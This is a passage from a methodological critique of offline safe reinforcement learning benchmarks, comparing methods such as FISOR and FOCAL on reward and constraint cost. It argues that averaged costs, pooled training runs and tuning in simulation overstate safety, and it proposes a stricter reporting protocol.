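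| COptiDICE | 2 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0 |
| Imitation of the whole log | 0 |

CPQ's second place means little, because its reward was below zero on ten of the 13 tasks it passed. Nine of these were driving tasks, and the other was the ant with a speed limit, where it scored −1.01. FISOR also passed two tasks with negative reward, scoring −0.04 on the swimming robot and −0.02 on CarButton1.

Some of the failures reflect the new limits more than worse behaviour. For example, imitation of the whole log ignores the limit. Its normalised cost on CarGoal1 rose from 0.33 in the 2023 table to 1.54 in the 2024 one, but the underlying cost rose only from roughly 11 to 15 units per episode.

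The choice of tasks also matters. Zheng and colleagues left out 12 tasks, including all eight that involve steering a point robot, as well as CarCircle2, where even imitating trajectories within the limit had failed badly.

### FISOR and FOCAL on the same tasks

Keswani and colleagues' table also has 26 tasks, but it replaces the two CarPush tasks with the hopper and the walker. FISOR and their method, FOCAL, both met the average-cost limit on all 26. FOCAL earned more reward on 16 tasks, FISOR on nine, and they tied on one.

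| Simulator | FISOR, reward | FISOR, cost | FOCAL, reward | FOCAL, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

FOCAL is clearly ahead on Safety-Gymnasium. On the driving tasks, FISOR earned about the same reward with roughly a third of the cost, so it looks better there. Averages from the two papers are not comparable because two of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks changed. That change alone raised FISOR's average reward there from 0.30 in 2024 to 0.33 here.

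Results on single tasks show more clearly how much reward these methods give up. The next table shows reward, with cost in brackets, and includes the other method with the highest reward among those whose average cost was within the limit. LSPC is an earlier method that, like FOCAL, uses a variational autoencoder.

| Task | FISOR | FOCAL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | −0.04 (0.00) | 0.13 (0.00) | LSPC, 0.62 (0.62) |
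| Ant, speed limit | 0.89 (0.00) | 0.81 (0.00) | LSPC, 0.98 (0.69) |
| Hopper | 0.14 (0.55) | 0.83 (0.00) | LSPC, 0.73 (0.45) |
| Walker | 0.57 (0.97) | 0.72 (0.42) | BCQ-Lag, 0.80 (0.00) |
| CarRun | 0.73 (0.14) | 0.83 (0.00) | COptiDICE, 0.92 (0.00) |
| Driving, medium roads, dense traffic | 0.49 (0.44) | 0.42 (0.79) | LSPC, 0.81 (0.68) |

FISOR and FOCAL traded reward for lower cost on the swimmer and the ant. On the walker and CarRun, their lower reward did not bring a lower cost, because an older method dominated both of them. LSPC also dominated FOCAL on the driving task. A method can therefore meet the limit on every task and still fall short of the frontier on some.

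*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* criticises FISOR for its low reward. Its own method, O3SRL, can be compared directly with FOCAL because both were tested on the same eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with the same limit of 5. O3SRL averages a reward of 0.51 and a cost of 0.16, nearly the same as FOCAL's 0.54 and 0.17. But O3SRL limits only average cost, while FOCAL tries to prevent every violation. This difference shows in the number of tasks with a reported cost of 0.00, which is two for O3SRL, four for FISOR and six for FOCAL. That count is more informative than the average for anyone who needs a hard constraint.

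### What a pass means

A policy passes if its average cost is at most 5 or 10 units per episode, depending on the simulator. FOCAL's cost on CarButton2 was 0.91 times the limit, or about 9 units per episode. If each violation adds 1 to the cost, a policy could commit nine violations in every episode and still pass. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results do not measure whether the policy satisfies the constraint in each state.

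A hard constraint allows no violations, so only results with zero cost can satisfy it. FOCAL has a normalised cost of 0.00 on ten of the 26 tasks and FISOR on seven, none of them driving tasks. Even 0.00 can be the result of rounding, because with a limit of 5 and 60 test episodes, a single violation adds only 1/300, or about 0.003, to the normalised cost.

Even if a policy violates no constraints in 20 episodes, the 95 per cent upper bound on its violation rate is still about 14 per cent, or one episode in seven. Pooling three such training runs gives 60 episodes and lowers the bound to about 5 per cent, but this bound applies to the average violation rate of the three policies, not to the rate of the one that somebody deploys.

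At its speed on the walking task, FOCAL could run 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps in only about 72 minutes, less than half its training time. FISOR would need about 15 hours. If none of the episodes violated the constraint, the bound would fall to 0.1 per cent.

FOCAL's zero-cost result on CarCircle looks doubtful. The main table reports a cost of 0.00 in all three training runs. In a separate check of the feasibility critic on the same task, Keswani and colleagues recorded 6,000 steps, probably 20 episodes of 300 steps. The error rates they report imply that about 970 of those steps came at or before a violation in the same episode, so at least four of the 20 episodes contained a violation. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The two tests may have used different saved versions of the policy, in which case the zero-cost result applies only to one version and can't be credited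 to the method.

### Averages that hide bad runs

Training the same method twice can produce two quite different policies, and the tables average the results of three. If the standard deviation is also published, readers can recover some information about the individual results, because the largest of three numbers exceeds their average by at least the standard deviation divided by √3.

FISOR and FOCAL both met the cost limit on all 26 tasks when the three runs were averaged, but neither kept every policy within it. On CarGoal1, FISOR's mean cost is 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.57. With three runs, the highest cost must be at least 0.57/√3, or 0.33, above the mean, so at least one policy had a cost of 1.16 or more and broke the limit. By the same calculation, at least one FISOR policy must have broken the limit on the walker, and at least one FOCAL policy must have done so on each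 of CarButton2, CarGoal2, and the hard roads with sparse and with average traffic.

The worst of these is FOCAL on CarGoal2, with a cost of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.10. As with O3SRL on DroneRun, a deviation that large means two policies had almost no cost and the third had a cost of about 1.9 times the limit. LSPC's result on the swimmer has the same pattern.

Averaging over tasks causes a similar problem. In the 2023 paper, imitating trajectories within the limit fails with an average driving cost of 1.20 over three representative tasks, but passes with 0.58 over all nine. One task, with a cost of 3.25, accounts for most of both averages.

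### Tuning with the simulator, and no frontier to compare with

Offline learning assumes that nobody can test a policy before choosing it, but researchers with a simulator routinely run such tests. Zheng and colleagues tried several values for two of FISOR's settings in simulation and used the best pair on all 26 tasks. Keswani and colleagues chose the number of candidate actions in the same way, using five tasks that also appear in their main table. On the hopper, generating 16 candidates instead of one raised the reward from 0.50 to 0.83 and cut the cost from 0.40 to zero.

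Some of these choices determine whether a method passes. FOCAL varies its candidate actions less when the agent is close to violating the constraint. On CarGoal1, this adaptive version passed with a constraint cost of 0.80, while three versions with a fixed amount of variation failed with costs between 1.36 and 1.63. It would have been hard to know which version to use without simulated episodes.

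Both papers use one group of settings for every task, which limits how closely the settings can fit any single task. Even so, the published results show what these methods can do after somebody has tuned them with information that an offline user lacks. That information has no easy substitute. An engineer with only a log would have to rely on off-policy evaluation, which *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes as highly unstable.

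The benchmark also provides no true frontier to compare scores with. A normalised reward of 1 is the best reward in the logged data, regardless of constraint cost, so a policy that keeps to the limit may be unable to reach it. Policies can also score above 1, as BCQ-Lag did on the half-cheetah, with a reward of 1.05 at 18 times the cost limit. FOCAL's average of 0.35 on the driving tasks could therefore be close to the best possible or far below it. On medium roads in dense traffic, LSPC earned 0.81 and FOCAL 0.42, which suggests that FOCAL is well below the best possible on at least some of these tasks.

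### A ratio that rewards the wrong policy

It is tempting to reduce reward and cost to one number. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, divide the percentage of cost saved by the percentage of reward lost, both relative to a learner with no constraint. Their learners practise in the simulator, so the results say nothing about offline methods, but anyone could use the ratio on DSRL. These are their figures for CarPush2, with costs in units per episode:

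| Policy | Reward | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.50 | 245 | |
| SAC-GAIL | 0.76 | 88 | 1.30 |
| ICRL, second version | 1.15 | 179 | 1.16 |
| SafeQIL | −0.62 | 57 | 0.54 |
| VICRL | −9.05 | 56 | 0.11 |
| Human demonstrator | 7.46 | 0 | |

SAC-GAIL comes first with a cost of 88, above the loosest limit Liu and colleagues set for Safety-Gymnasium, which is 80. ICRL comes second with a cost of 179, ahead of SafeQIL, whose cost is 57. The ratio doesn't include a cost limit, so it doesn't show whether a cost is acceptable. It also favours tiny changes. A policy that saved 1 per cent of the cost and lost 0.1 per cent of the reward would score 10 and rank above every method in the table.

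Papadopoulos and Vouros apply the ratio only to the learners. If they also applied it to the human demonstrator, the best policy in the table would rank last. The demonstrator had no violations and earned five times as much reward as the unconstrained learner, so the reward "lost" is −397 per cent and the ratio is −0.25.

Papadopoulos and Vouros also calculate a stricter version that adds the standard deviation to each cost and subtracts it from each reward. This moves SafeQIL above ICRL, but SAC-GAIL stays first. The choice of metric matters even more here because they tuned all the methods to improve this trade-off.

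### A reporting protocol

Most of these faults are cheap to fix. A paper that claims a good trade-off between reward and a constraint could report the following:

1. *Selection.* Choose the settings and the final policy using the log alone, and run the simulator only afterwards. If that is impossible, say which choices used simulated results and on which tasks.
2. *A curve.* Plot reward against cost at several limits, including a very strict one, without averaging over the limits.
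3. *Violation frequency.* At each limit, give the share of episodes with any violation and the share whose cost exceeds the limit, both with 95 per cent intervals. Showing a violation rate below 1 per cent takes about 300 clean episodes per policy.
4. *The worst run.* List every training run separately, and judge the method by the worst of them.
5. *A reward gap at equal cost.* Compare the policy with a reference that has the same cost. The dataset frontier is one candidate, and an expert trained in the simulator under the same limit is a better one. For a hard constraint, compare only policies with no observed violations.

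In the published table, FOCAL's result on CarGoal2 is a pass, with a reward of 0.21 and a cost of 0.65.

| Item | FOCAL on CarGoal2 |
|---|---|
| Selection | Used simulated results, though from other tasks |
| Curve | One point, at a limit of 10 |
| Violation frequency | Not reported, and the average cost can't supply it |
| Worst run | About 19 units per episode, nearly twice the limit |
| Reward gap at equal cost | 0.13 above the other methods; unknown for the frontier |

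No other method in the table has FOCAL's average cost of 6.5 units, so the reference for the last row is a mixture of two methods. Using FISOR (reward 0.06, cost 3.3) on about 94 per cent of episodes and the constrained decision transformer (reward 0.45, cost 60.5) on the rest gives an average cost of 6.5 and a reward of 0.08. No other mixture of the competing methods gives a higher reward at that cost, so FOCAL, averaged over its three policies, made a real improvement on this task.

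Considering the worst run changes the conclusion, because one of the three policies failed even the average-cost limit. An engineer who had trained only that policy, and could check it only against the log, might well have deployed it.
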